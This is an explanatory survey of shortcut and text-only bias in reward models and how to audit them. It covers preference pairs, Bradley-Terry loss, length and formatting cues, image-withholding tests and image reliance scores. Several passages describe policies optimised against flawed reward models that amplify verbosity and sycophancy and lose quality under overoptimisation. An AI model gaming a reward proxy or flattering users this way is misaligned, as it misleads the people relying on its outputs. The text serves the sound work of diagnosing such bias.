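# Shortcut and unimodal bias in the evaluation of reward models

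## What a reward model is and how a shortcut raises its score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers train large language models to raise this number because human judges cannot rate the millions of responses that training produces. Most reward models begin as language models. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) took a vision-language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score.

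A reward model's score is useful only to the extent that it tracks quality. The model can pass an ordinary test by relying on a shortcut, a feature that merely tends to accompany good responses, such as length. It can also pass by scoring a description of a photograph without taking the photograph into account.

### Preference pairs, the training loss and accuracy

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person, or often another AI model) has marked as better. That one is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. For example, a prompt might contain a photo of three chairs and the question "How many chairs are there?" The annotator chooses response A, "Three," over response B, "There are four chairs, set around an oak table by the window."

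Training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

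If the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.690, and the loss is 0.371. With the scores swapped, the difference is −0.8 and the loss rises to 1.171. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual test measure, is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The chairs pair counts as correct with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and would also count as correct with 0.41 and 0.40. Random guessing gives 50%. Neither the loss nor the accuracy includes the annotator's reason for choosing A.

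### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preference label in some data but does not itself make a response better. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (siding with the user whether or not the user is right) as examples, and *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases. A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, in which case length is partly a legitimate signal. Length is a shortcut to the extent that the score rises with words that add nothing.

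When a response's quality depends on an image as well as text, a text-only shortcut is one available from the text alone. The literature often calls reliance on it unimodal bias, a modality being a type of input. "Unimodal" could refer to either input, but Li and colleagues use it to mean text-only, which is the usual sense for reward models. The asymmetry arises because both responses in a pair normally belong to the same image, so a score computed from the image alone would be equal for both and could not rank them. Over-reliance on the image has to take a less direct form, such as giving a high score to any response that names objects in the picture, whatever the question was.

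When the two responses in a preference pair differ on a suspected shortcut, the pair is shortcut-consistent if the shortcut favors the chosen response and shortcut-breaking if it favors the rejected one. The chairs pair breaks the length shortcut because the longer response, B, is wrong. If the photo showed four chairs instead, B would be the chosen response and the same two sentences would form a shortcut-consistent pair. A model without access to the photo would give each sentence the same score in both cases, so it would get exactly one of the two pairs right.

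### One accuracy, three models

If the chosen response is the longer one in 700 of 1,000 preference pairs, a model that always prefers the longer response gets those 700 right and the other 300 wrong, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If a second model ignores length, judges content, and is right 70% of the time in each group, its overall accuracy is also 70%.

The training loss does not distinguish them either. If each model scores one response 0.847 higher than the other, the difference at which the sigmoid equals 0.70, both models have an average loss of 0.611. Suppose a third model's score is the sum of the other two. When content and length favour the same response, that response leads by 1.694, and when they conflict, the scores tie and a coin flip breaks the tie.

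| Score based on | 700 consistent pairs | 300 breaking pairs | All pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.611 |
| Content only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| Content plus length | 85% | 35% | 70% | 0.541 |

The third model has the lowest loss, so training on these pairs favours it over the model that judges content alone. A reward model can therefore learn a shortcut even when it has also learned to judge content. The accuracy gap is accuracy on consistent pairs minus accuracy on breaking pairs. It is 100 points for the first model, 0 for the second and 50 for the third, but overall accuracy does not show these differences.

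The overall figure also depends on the mixture of pairs. On a test set with 500 pairs of each kind, the three models would score 50%, 70% and 60%. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found much the same in real data. They studied judges, which are general vision-language models prompted to say which of two responses is better, and the cue they suspected was informativeness, or how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. In one benchmark the human annotators had preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. Judges with accuracies above 65% on that mixture fell to around 55% once the researchers had balanced the two groups. The judges were the same throughout. (GPT-4o, itself one of the judges under study, decided which answer was more informative, so the sorting is only as good as its labels.)

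An in-distribution test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. It normally has the same mix of examples as the training set, so a shortcut that worked in training will work there too. An out-of-distribution test uses data from another source, where the cue behind the shortcut may be weaker, absent or reversed. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on each of three vision-language preference datasets and tested each model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% in distribution and 68.1% out of distribution. A drop this large is a reason to look for shortcuts, but it doesn't prove there is one, because the other source may have harder pairs or annotators with different standards.

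### What optimisation does to a shortcut

Reward models have two main uses, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started. Best-of-n selection generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy further.

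An accuracy test uses responses that have already been chosen, but optimisation uses the reward model's score to choose them, so a small bias in the score can become a large one in the output. For example, if one response in five contains some cue, and the reward model scores every response with the cue above every response without it, best-of-16 selection returns a response with the cue 97% of the time. It returns one without the cue only when all sixteen lack it (0.8^16 ≈ 0.03).

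Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A response's reward quantile, U, is the probability that a fresh response from the same policy scores no higher. Best-of-n selection changes the average level of a feature by n times the covariance between that feature and U^(n−1). As n grows, U^(n−1) puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring responses, so the feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among them. They derive a matching result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and both results hold for any bounded feature, not only sycophancy. This matters for audits because responses with the cue can have a lower average score than the rest and still become more common under strong optimisation, if a few of them have extremely high scores.

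*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a gain in reward came from longer outputs. One of its datasets was WebGPT, a set of human preferences between long answers to open questions. People preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, only a slight bias toward length. Yet PPO against a reward model trained on this data increased the average output from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230, and among outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a heavier KL penalty, which kept the outputs shorter, 15% of the gain remained.

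A response can get worse as its score goes up. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection it followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also note that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the gains without reversing them, so such noise alone can't explain the fall.

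How much optimisation is useful depends on the data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In both studies the labels came from the gold model, and neither study separates shortcuts from the proxy's other errors. Still, the logarithm suggests that collecting more comparisons allows only a little more useful optimisation, even when the labels are unbiased.

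In an example closer to practice, Li and colleagues had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each benchmark question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset had correctly ranked 87.0% of held-out pairs from that dataset. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, the answers it selected scored 39.9, against 43.4 with no selection. A reward model trained on the VLFeedback dataset had almost the same in-distribution accuracy (87.1%) but raised the MM-Vet score to 49.0. In-distribution accuracy therefore did not distinguish the model that lowered the MM-Vet score from the one that raised it. The comparison does not isolate shortcuts as the cause, and the RLHF-V model did help on a benchmark for hallucinated content.

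Even broader benchmarks only loosely predict how well a language model will perform after it is trained against a reward model. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of nine reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but the language models trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists first saw this problem in animals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) retells the story of rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were smelling the paint. Machine-learning researchers had long described similar failures as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on its questioner's body language. The paper groups these failures under the name "shortcut learning" and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do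 well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. It also warns that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts.

Text-only shortcuts have also been studied in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, noticed that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time in a popular dataset. A model given no images scored 48.2% on the whole dataset, compared with 60.4% for the best model given images. To counter this, they collected a second, similar image with a different answer for most questions, and the best model's score fell to 54.2% on the balanced set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) instead re-split the data so that the most common answers differed between training and test. For "what sport" questions, for example, the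 most common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Every model tested did markedly worse on the new split.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) reported in *RUBi* that, even after balancing, a question-only model still answered about 44% of the dataset correctly. They used such models to measure what they called unimodal biases, and Li and colleagues applied the term to reward models. There is arguably more room for these biases in reward models, because the text includes two complete responses, and any consistent difference in style between them can serve as a cue.

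### The order of an audit

An auditor first checks which simple cues predict the label in the preference data. The auditor then withholds part of the input, for example by training a text-only model, and measures how much accuracy remains. Next, the auditor splits the test set by whether a text-only model gets each example right; the resulting gap is called shortcut-failure degradation. The auditor also splits the test set by named features such as length, and builds new pairs in which style does not predict quality. Some gap can appear without any shortcut, so the auditor needs to work out its expected size before drawing a conclusion. After a repair, the auditor repeats the measurements on the new model.

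## Finding the shortcuts that preference data offers

The first step in an audit is to count how often each simple feature coincides with the preference label, which can be done before anyone runs the reward model.

### Tabulating a feature against the label

For a feature that a short program can detect, such as a bulleted list, the auditor checks both responses in every pair and enters the pair in a two-by-two table. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such tables for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. In the pairs where only one response had list-style formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. The counts below are invented, but they reproduce that share.

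| | Rejected response has a list | Rejected response has none |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has a list | 700 | 393 |
| Chosen response has none | 207 | 1,200 |

In 600 of the 2,500 pairs, only one response has a list, and that response is the chosen one in 393 of them (65.5%). The cue cannot rank the other 1,900 pairs, because both responses have a list or both lack one. An auditor who instead compared how common lists are among all chosen responses (43.7%) and all rejected ones (36.3%) would underestimate how well the cue predicts the choice where it applies. But a model that followed the cue and guessed on the remaining pairs would get only 53.7% of all pairs right. An auditor should therefore report both the 65.5% share and the number of pairs the cue applies to.

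The number of differing pairs also determines how far to trust the share. For technical jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues found a share of 54.4%. If jargon had no connection with the label, the share would still vary around 50% by chance, with a standard error of 50/√m percentage points for m differing pairs. With 200 such pairs the standard error is 3.5 points, so 54.4% could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is 1.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A small but real imbalance is still worth recording, because optimisation can amplify it, as it did with the slight preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data.

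Length is as useful a shortcut when the chosen response is usually the shorter one as when it is usually the longer one. Li and colleagues found that the chosen response was longer in 31.5% of pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V, their three vision-language training sets. A model could therefore get up to 68.5% of the POVID pairs right by preferring the shorter response, and 67.8% of the RLHF-V pairs right by preferring the longer one. Either preference would be wrong on most pairs in the other dataset.

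Length alone cannot explain the results, though. The reward model that Li and colleagues trained on RLHF-V scored 75.0% on POVID's test pairs. If those pairs have the same length imbalance as the training pairs, a model that always preferred the longer response would have scored about 31.5%. The table therefore shows that the cue is available in the data, but measuring how much a given model relies on it takes a separate test.

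A table also doesn't show that annotators liked the feature itself. Answers with lists tend to be longer and more complete, and people may have been choosing completeness. One remedy is to tabulate lists again using only pairs of similar length, but this deals with one confounder at a time. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. Across the five features they studied (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), human judges leaned slightly against responses with more of the feature, while a strong reward model favoured them. The average correlations between having more of the feature and being preferred were −0.12 for the judges and +0.36 for the model.

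### Automated discovery and the RewardBench 2 categories

To tabulate features, an auditor needs a list of them, and that list will contain the ones already in the literature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features. Its program gives a language model small batches of examples with the labels removed, and prompts it to describe recurring surface patterns and write a line of Python for each that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks whether the code matches the description, and the first rewrites it if not. The program then discards near-duplicates and runs the remaining code on the whole dataset.

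The program then applies Fisher's exact test, a significance test for two-by-two tables, to each combination of pattern and label, and corrects for the number of tests. It keeps a pattern only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the result also holds on a separate 30% of the data. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association.

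Ravuru and Srivastava ran these stages separately on each of the six categories of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table gives one pattern for each category in which they found any. "Precision" is the share of responses with the pattern that have the label in question.

| Category | Significant patterns | Example | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on the question) | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
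| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | 4 | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 50% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | None | None | None |

The precision column is misleading on its own because most responses in this benchmark are rejected. In Math, 50% of the responses containing "step by step" are chosen, compared with only about 21% of those without it. The second figure comes from dividing the odds for responses with the phrase, which are 1, by the odds ratio, which gives odds of 0.27. A precision of 50% therefore indicates a strong association here. By the same calculation, 18% of the Focus responses over 300 words were chosen, compared with 58% of the shorter ones.

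In both Focus and Ties, the preferred answers tend to be shorter, though the imbalance is much milder in Ties, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as built to be neutral on length. They present the Focus result as recovering known reward-model biases, but reward models tend to favour long, formatted answers, and in Focus those are mostly the rejected ones. A reward model with that bias would lose accuracy in Focus, while one that favoured short answers would score well there without assessing whether an answer stayed on the question. The effect of formatting also differs by category. Section headers are associated with chosen responses in Factuality, while bullet points and bold text are associated with rejected ones in Focus. A preference for formatting could raise one category's score and lower another's, and the benchmark average might hardly change, so an auditor should tabulate each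 category separately.

Some of the patterns are not clearly shortcuts. Declining is often the right response to a harmful request, so an apology in the Safety category partly reflects what makes the response better. It becomes a shortcut when a reward model gives any apology a high score, even in reply to a harmless question. Other patterns are accidents of a small dataset. In Ties, responses that name a Harry Potter house are more likely to be chosen, with an odds ratio of 3.60, presumably because one of the questions was about the houses. The totals in the table also count overlapping patterns, such as "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words", so the 163 patterns represent far fewer separate cues.

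Ravuru and Srivastava did not run a reward model on RewardBench 2, so these results show only which shortcuts the data offers. Their main experiment shows how much those can differ from the shortcuts a model uses. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found ten patterns in the training data that predicted the answer. They then edited sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, though both were trained on the same data. Neither depended on the pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, but that test had only 27 edited examples and could have missed a modest effect.

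### How the collection method leaves a trace

How a dataset was made often suggests which cues to look for. The three vision-language datasets that Li and colleagues used all contain questions about images and requests for captions, but they differ in how their preference labels were obtained.

- VLFeedback is the largest, with 79,258 training prompts. Each prompt has four responses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, supplied the preferences.
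- POVID has 16,336 training prompts. Its makers took a standard answer as the chosen response and created the rejected one by inserting hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support.
- RLHF-V has 5,265 training prompts. People corrected the errors in a model's response, and the pair consists of the response before and after correction.

In POVID, the two responses differ by a known operation, so anything the operation tends to add will mark the rejected response. Li and colleagues noticed that the inserted text often contained descriptive detail irrelevant to the question. The wrong answer in the earlier chair example, for instance, mentions a table and a window that the question didn't ask about. A reward model can learn to lower the score for such detail without counting the chairs. The extra detail would also explain why the chosen response in POVID is usually not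 the longer one.

The trace is a nearly perfect predictor, since a reward model trained and tested without the images still ranks almost every POVID pair correctly. But it is also fragile. When Li and colleagues slightly changed both responses in one pair, neither the ordinary reward model nor the text-only one gave the chosen response the higher score. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the POVID-trained model's accuracy on other datasets, which was 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% (slightly worse than guessing) on RLHF-V.

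The other two methods probably leave cues to the label as well. In RLHF-V, a human has edited only one of the two responses, so signs of editing could predict the label. In VLFeedback, the most likely cues are features that GPT-4V rates highly and features typical of the models that wrote the better answers. These cues are guesses based on how the datasets were built, and an auditor would have to tabulate them to check.

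VLFeedback's larger size does not explain why it transfers better to other datasets. When Li and colleagues cut its training set from 79,000 prompts to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%, still well above the averages for models trained on RLHF-V (71.3%) and POVID (53.9%). They attribute the difference mainly to the strength of the text-only shortcuts in each dataset. This is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, their images and the models that wrote the responses.

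### Why training picks up the easy cue

The loss function is one reason that models come to rely on cues available in the data. If m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss on a pair is −ln σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The size of that slope determines how strongly the pair changes the model. It is 0.5 at m = 0, but only 0.047 once a textual cue has raised m to 3. Learning to use the image would then barely reduce the loss on that pair. In a dataset like POVID, where the cue works on nearly every pair, few pairs are left from which the model would learn to use the image.

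This explanation requires the model to learn the cue first, and Li and colleagues argue that it does because text is easier to use than images. An image contains many details, such as shapes, textures and background objects, and perhaps one is relevant to the question, while the irrelevant phrase in a rejected response appears directly in the text. Their training setup may have increased this difference, since they kept the image-processing part of the model fixed and adjusted only the language part, the connection between the two and the layer that outputs the score.

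They tested the argument by changing how much visual detail the model received. Their system splits each image into patches, at most six in the main experiments, and encodes each patch separately. If models fall back on text because the image is hard to read, allowing more patches should weaken the shortcut. With more patches, in-distribution accuracy stayed about the same, but accuracy on other datasets generally improved, and accuracy suffered less on the pairs where text-only cues fail. The exception was the model trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. The improvements were small, and going from six patches to twelve hardly reduced the dependence on text. More visual detail could also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so the experiment gives the argument only modest support.

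Research on other multimodal networks is consistent with this. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that such training is "greedy", meaning that the network comes to rely on whichever input is fastest to learn from, even when both inputs predict the answer. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes how this happens when a single loss trains all the parts together: the input that quickly lowers the loss comes to dominate the updates, and the parts that process the other inputs change little.

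*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) summarises a mathematical theory of this unimodal bias. If a network's weights start near zero, it first learns to use only one input and later learns to use both. The statistics of the data determine which input it learns to use first, and that input is not necessarily the one that would reduce the loss more.

A network can learn one input first even when another would reduce its error more. Suppose a linear network with two layers of weights for each input must predict y = 0.5t + 3v, where t stands for the text and v for the image. The two inputs are independent with mean zero, and their variances are 16 and 1. Using the text alone removes 0.5² × 16 = 4 units of squared error, and using the image alone removes 3² × 1 = 9. But while the weights are small, they grow exponentially at a rate equal to the covariance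 between the input and the target, which is 0.5 × 16 = 8 for the text and 3 × 1 = 3 for the image. The network therefore learns the text first, although the image would remove more than twice as much error.

The theory predicts that the one-input phase lasts longer when the network combines its inputs at a deeper layer. When the network has more parameters than the data can determine, a long phase can leave a permanent bias. These results come from linear networks and extend to nonlinear ones only in certain settings. A reward model built from a pretrained vision-language model does not start with weights near zero, so the theory is at best an analogy here. It still suggests checking how long training lasted when auditing a reward model. Li and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, and if reward models go through a text-only phase, a run that short could end during it.

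### Which model wrote the response, and who rated it

Cues can also come from facts about data collection that the text never states. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studied two datasets of human preferences between text responses. In PRISM (57,900 pairs), 21 language models wrote the first-turn responses. In the other, which the study calls COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs), one model wrote all the responses in a given turn.

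The researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and held out of the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the model's average probability of ranking it correctly in the 20 runs minus the average in the other five. For example, a pair with a probability of 0.95 when the model has trained on it and 0.40 when it has not scores 0.55. A high score means that the model could not work out the answer from other pairs and had to memorise it. They then fitted a second model to predict these quantities from 84 features of each response and from the datasets' own records, and measured how much each feature contributed.

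In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward model never received that information, but it could detect each language model's style. It had learned to score responses from some language models higher, roughly the ones that people also preferred, and it did much worse on unseen pairs in which the usual favourite had lost. Style is informative because better language models write better answers on average. It is still a shortcut, because coming from a better model does not make a particular answer good, and it will mislead the reward model whenever a strong model makes a mistake.

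On COMMUNITY, reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from raters with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these raters and the others in English proficiency or topics discussed, but nearly all of these raters had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The researchers conclude that the reward models were memorising something specific to this group through its prompts and preferences.

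The study also found that the reward models had familiar biases on unseen pairs, favouring longer, more complex responses and ones that complied with the request. They had to memorise the pairs in which annotators had preferred a brief answer or a refusal. In both datasets they also memorised the pairs that annotators found easy, where one response was far better than the other. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that a model can safely widen the score difference on these pairs, which reduces its loss but hardly helps it on new data.

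These are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The main experiments used a model with about one billion parameters, but a smaller set of experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The findings suggest that audits should tabulate the metadata as well as the text. If the dataset identifies the model behind each response, the auditor can calculate how often each model's responses win. The auditor can do the same for the source dataset and the labelling method, and check whether the patterns differ between groups of raters. Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend tests that hold out entire groups of users or response models, so that a reward model cannot benefit from having learned patterns specific to them.

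### Cues that nobody has named

The tables so far cover only features that a person or program has already identified, so they can miss a lot. Li and colleagues removed pairs from each test set until the chosen and rejected responses were each the longer one equally often, and their text-only models lost only a little accuracy. An auditor who tabulated length and corrected the imbalance would have left most of the text-only signal in place.

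UNMASK widens the list of features, but each one must be a rule that a line of code can check. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts based on meaning, topic or overall style. None of their 95 candidate patterns was significant in the instruction-following category, and they note that this could mean either that the category has no surface cues or that their rules could not express them.

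Another approach is to let a model find the features first and name them afterwards. Verhoeven and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learned to represent the difference between two responses with about four active features out of 32. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that a second language model could apply consistently. In PRISM, this method revealed very short chosen responses, some of them a single word, among the pairs that the reward models had to memorise. In COMMUNITY, the features were much harder to tell apart.

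Li and colleagues doubt that inspection could find every shortcut, because large datasets contain some that people may be unable to observe. An auditor can still train a reward model on the same pairs with the images removed, which measures the combined strength of the textual cues without identifying them.

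## Withholding part of the input to see what the score depends on

An auditor can withhold the image during training or testing. Training a text-only reward model measures the textual cues in the data. Removing the image only at test time shows how well an already trained reward model can rank responses from text. An auditor needs both results because a model does not always learn the shortcuts in its training data.

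### Training and testing without images

Li and colleagues ran both experiments on InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model. For each of their three datasets, they trained one reward model with images and one without, starting from the same weights and using the same pairs. They then tested each model with and without images. They kept the test images out of the training sets so that no model could benefit from memorising them. All accuracies below are in-distribution.

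| Trained | Tested | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | None |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| Without images | With images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

Models that never received an image came within 1.2 points of the ordinary reward models' accuracy on average, so the text in these datasets is almost enough to reproduce it. Balancing the test sets for length hardly changes this result. The text-only figures are lower bounds on what the text can predict, since a larger model or one trained for longer might find more cues.

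The bottom row describes the ordinary reward models, which had images throughout training. When tested without images, they lost 2.8 points on average. RLHF-V's test set has 400 pairs, so the loss there is a net 11 pairs. These models can evidently work from text alone. This experiment is also the one an auditor can nearly always run, because it requires neither the training data nor the compute to train a second model.

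The table doesn't show whether the ordinary models ignore the image. If the text and the image are each enough to identify the better response in a pair, a model that checks the image whenever it has one could still get that pair right without it. In POVID, text alone gives 99.5% accuracy, so almost no pairs remain on which the image could make a difference, and an in-distribution test cannot distinguish a model that checks the image from one that does not.

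### Accuracy on the other datasets

Testing on other datasets can help tell these two kinds of model apart. The earlier averages of 91.4% in distribution and 68.1% out of distribution come from the nine results below. All of these models were trained and tested with images.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
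| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

All models in a column were tested on the same pairs, so harder test pairs could explain differences only along a row. On the RLHF-V pairs, accuracy ranges from 87.0% for the model trained on RLHF-V to 47.8% for the one trained on POVID. Accuracy does not always fall on a new dataset, since the VLFeedback model did slightly better on POVID's pairs (89.5%, middle column) than on held-out pairs from its own source (87.1%).

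The 47.8% is 191 correct answers out of 400. Guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. What the model learned from POVID was therefore of no use on RLHF-V. Good evidence that the model learned something backwards on RLHF-V would require an accuracy clearly below 50%.

Li and colleagues also tested their text-only models across datasets. The models did well in distribution but poorly on other datasets. The researchers conclude that the text cues are shortcuts, valid only in the dataset where the model learned them.

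### When text is legitimate evidence

A serious objection to treating high text-only accuracy as a sign of bias is that a reader can find some faults without seeing the image. A response can stray from the question, contradict itself or make a false claim about the world. A good reward model should use such evidence.

Models can often answer questions from the text alone, even when a benchmark's designers meant the image to be essential. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the questions from 18 vision-language benchmarks without the images. The models correctly answered 66.7% of the questions on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Both figures include lucky guesses. The researchers discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because the models answered them too often without the image. They attribute this to wording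 that reveals the answer and to world knowledge that makes the image unnecessary. Both are defects in a test of visual understanding, but a reward model is supposed to use world knowledge to reject false responses.

Li and colleagues argue that a genuine sign of quality should hold in other datasets too. This relies on the assumption, which they call the invariance condition, that some representation of the input predicts the label in the same way in every dataset. In other words, all three datasets share one standard of quality, which the researchers describe as the pursuit of faithful and helpful responses.

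This assumption may not hold. The labels in VLFeedback come from GPT-4V's preferences, while those in POVID record which response contains inserted errors. A rater who values thoroughness may prefer a detailed answer with one small mistake to a bare correct one. Detail would then be a legitimate cue to that rater's preferences, but it would be misleading when responses are judged strictly on correctness. Even a model that had learned the rater's standard perfectly would therefore score lower on a test of correctness.

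Accuracy can also fall when everyone agrees which response is better. Suppose that 70% of the pairs in one dataset contain an off-topic response, which a model correctly rejects, and that the model guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 85%. In another dataset, only 20% of pairs contain an off-topic response, so the same model scores 60%. The 25-point drop occurs without any shortcut, because relevance, a legitimate cue, separates the responses in fewer pairs.

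The argument from transfer is strongest for POVID and RLHF-V. In both datasets, the rejected response is mainly the one with claims that the image does not support, so a model that had learned to compare claims with the image should do well on both. Yet the model trained on POVID did no better than chance on RLHF-V. The errors in RLHF-V may be subtler, since they are a model's own mistakes rather than deliberate insertions, but the model trained on VLFeedback still ranked 69.0% of the same pairs correctly. POVID's near-perfect text cue therefore looks like a shortcut.

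The case is weaker for VLFeedback. Text alone predicts 85.4% of its labels, but the ordinary model trained on it transfers fairly well, and some of what that model learned from the text may be legitimate. An auditor could check by showing people the same pairs without the images and asking them to choose the better response and explain why. If they match the text-only model's accuracy and give good reasons, the cues are probably legitimate. If the text-only model does far better than people, it is more likely to be using traces of how the dataset was made.

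### The image reliance score

Zou and colleagues applied the test-time version to judges. They define the image reliance score as a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, so its image reliance score was 0.99 points. Across six judges, image reliance scores ranged from −1.01 to 2.89 points on that benchmark and from 1.88 to 4.02 points on VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs.

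A difference of one point is hard to interpret on its own, because a judge that is only slightly better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. A remedy is to subtract chance from both accuracies and take the ratio:

share retained = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to check how much vision-language benchmarks depend on their images. It sets chance accuracy to the average of 1/k for multiple-choice questions with k options, and to zero for free-form answers. Dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with images gives similar ratios for BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.85). Correcting for chance lowers the ratio to 0.66 for MathVerse and to 0.27 for BLINK, where guessing would account for most of the accuracy without images.

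Chance accuracy is 50% for a choice between two responses, so GPT-4o's retained share on MLLM-as-a-Judge is (65.46 − 50) / (66.45 − 50) = 15.46 / 16.45, or about 0.94. On VL-RewardBench it is 7.92 / 11.12, or about 0.71. The next table shows accuracies from Zou and colleagues and the retained shares calculated from them.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: with image | Without | Retained | VL-RewardBench: with image | Without | Retained |
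|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 0.94 | 61.12 | 57.92 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 0.88 | 56.25 | 53.71 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28 | 62.46 | 0.82 | 59.46 | 55.44 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | 65.48 | 1.01 | 56.01 | 54.13 | 0.69 |
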